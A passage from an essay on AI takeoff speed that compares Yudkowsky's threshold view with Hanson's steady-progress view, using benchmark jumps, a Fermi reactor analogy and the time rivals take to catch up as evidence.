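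The jump on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore poor evidence that one system is about to get far ahead of all others, especially since two rival companies took part in it. But the arithmetic of long tasks also partly supports Yudkowsky. A complete AI research project has many steps, so models might improve smoothly for years and then, within a few months, become able to finish whole projects.

Steady progress before the threshold would not count against Yudkowsky. Fermi's instruments showed the radiation repeatedly rising and levelling off before the last adjustment, and anyone extending that pattern would have expected it to level off again. Hanson also predicts steady progress, but because he thinks there is no threshold ahead. Figures from a period in which people still do much of the research therefore cannot show which of them is right.

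The time that rivals need to catch up may be more informative than the speed of progress. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month delay equals a gap of about five points. If the pace doubled and the delay stayed the same, the gap would grow to about nine points, and further acceleration would widen it more. Hanson's view implies that the delay should shrink as AI speeds up copying as well as invention. A delay that stayed at four months or lengthened would support Yudkowsky's view.
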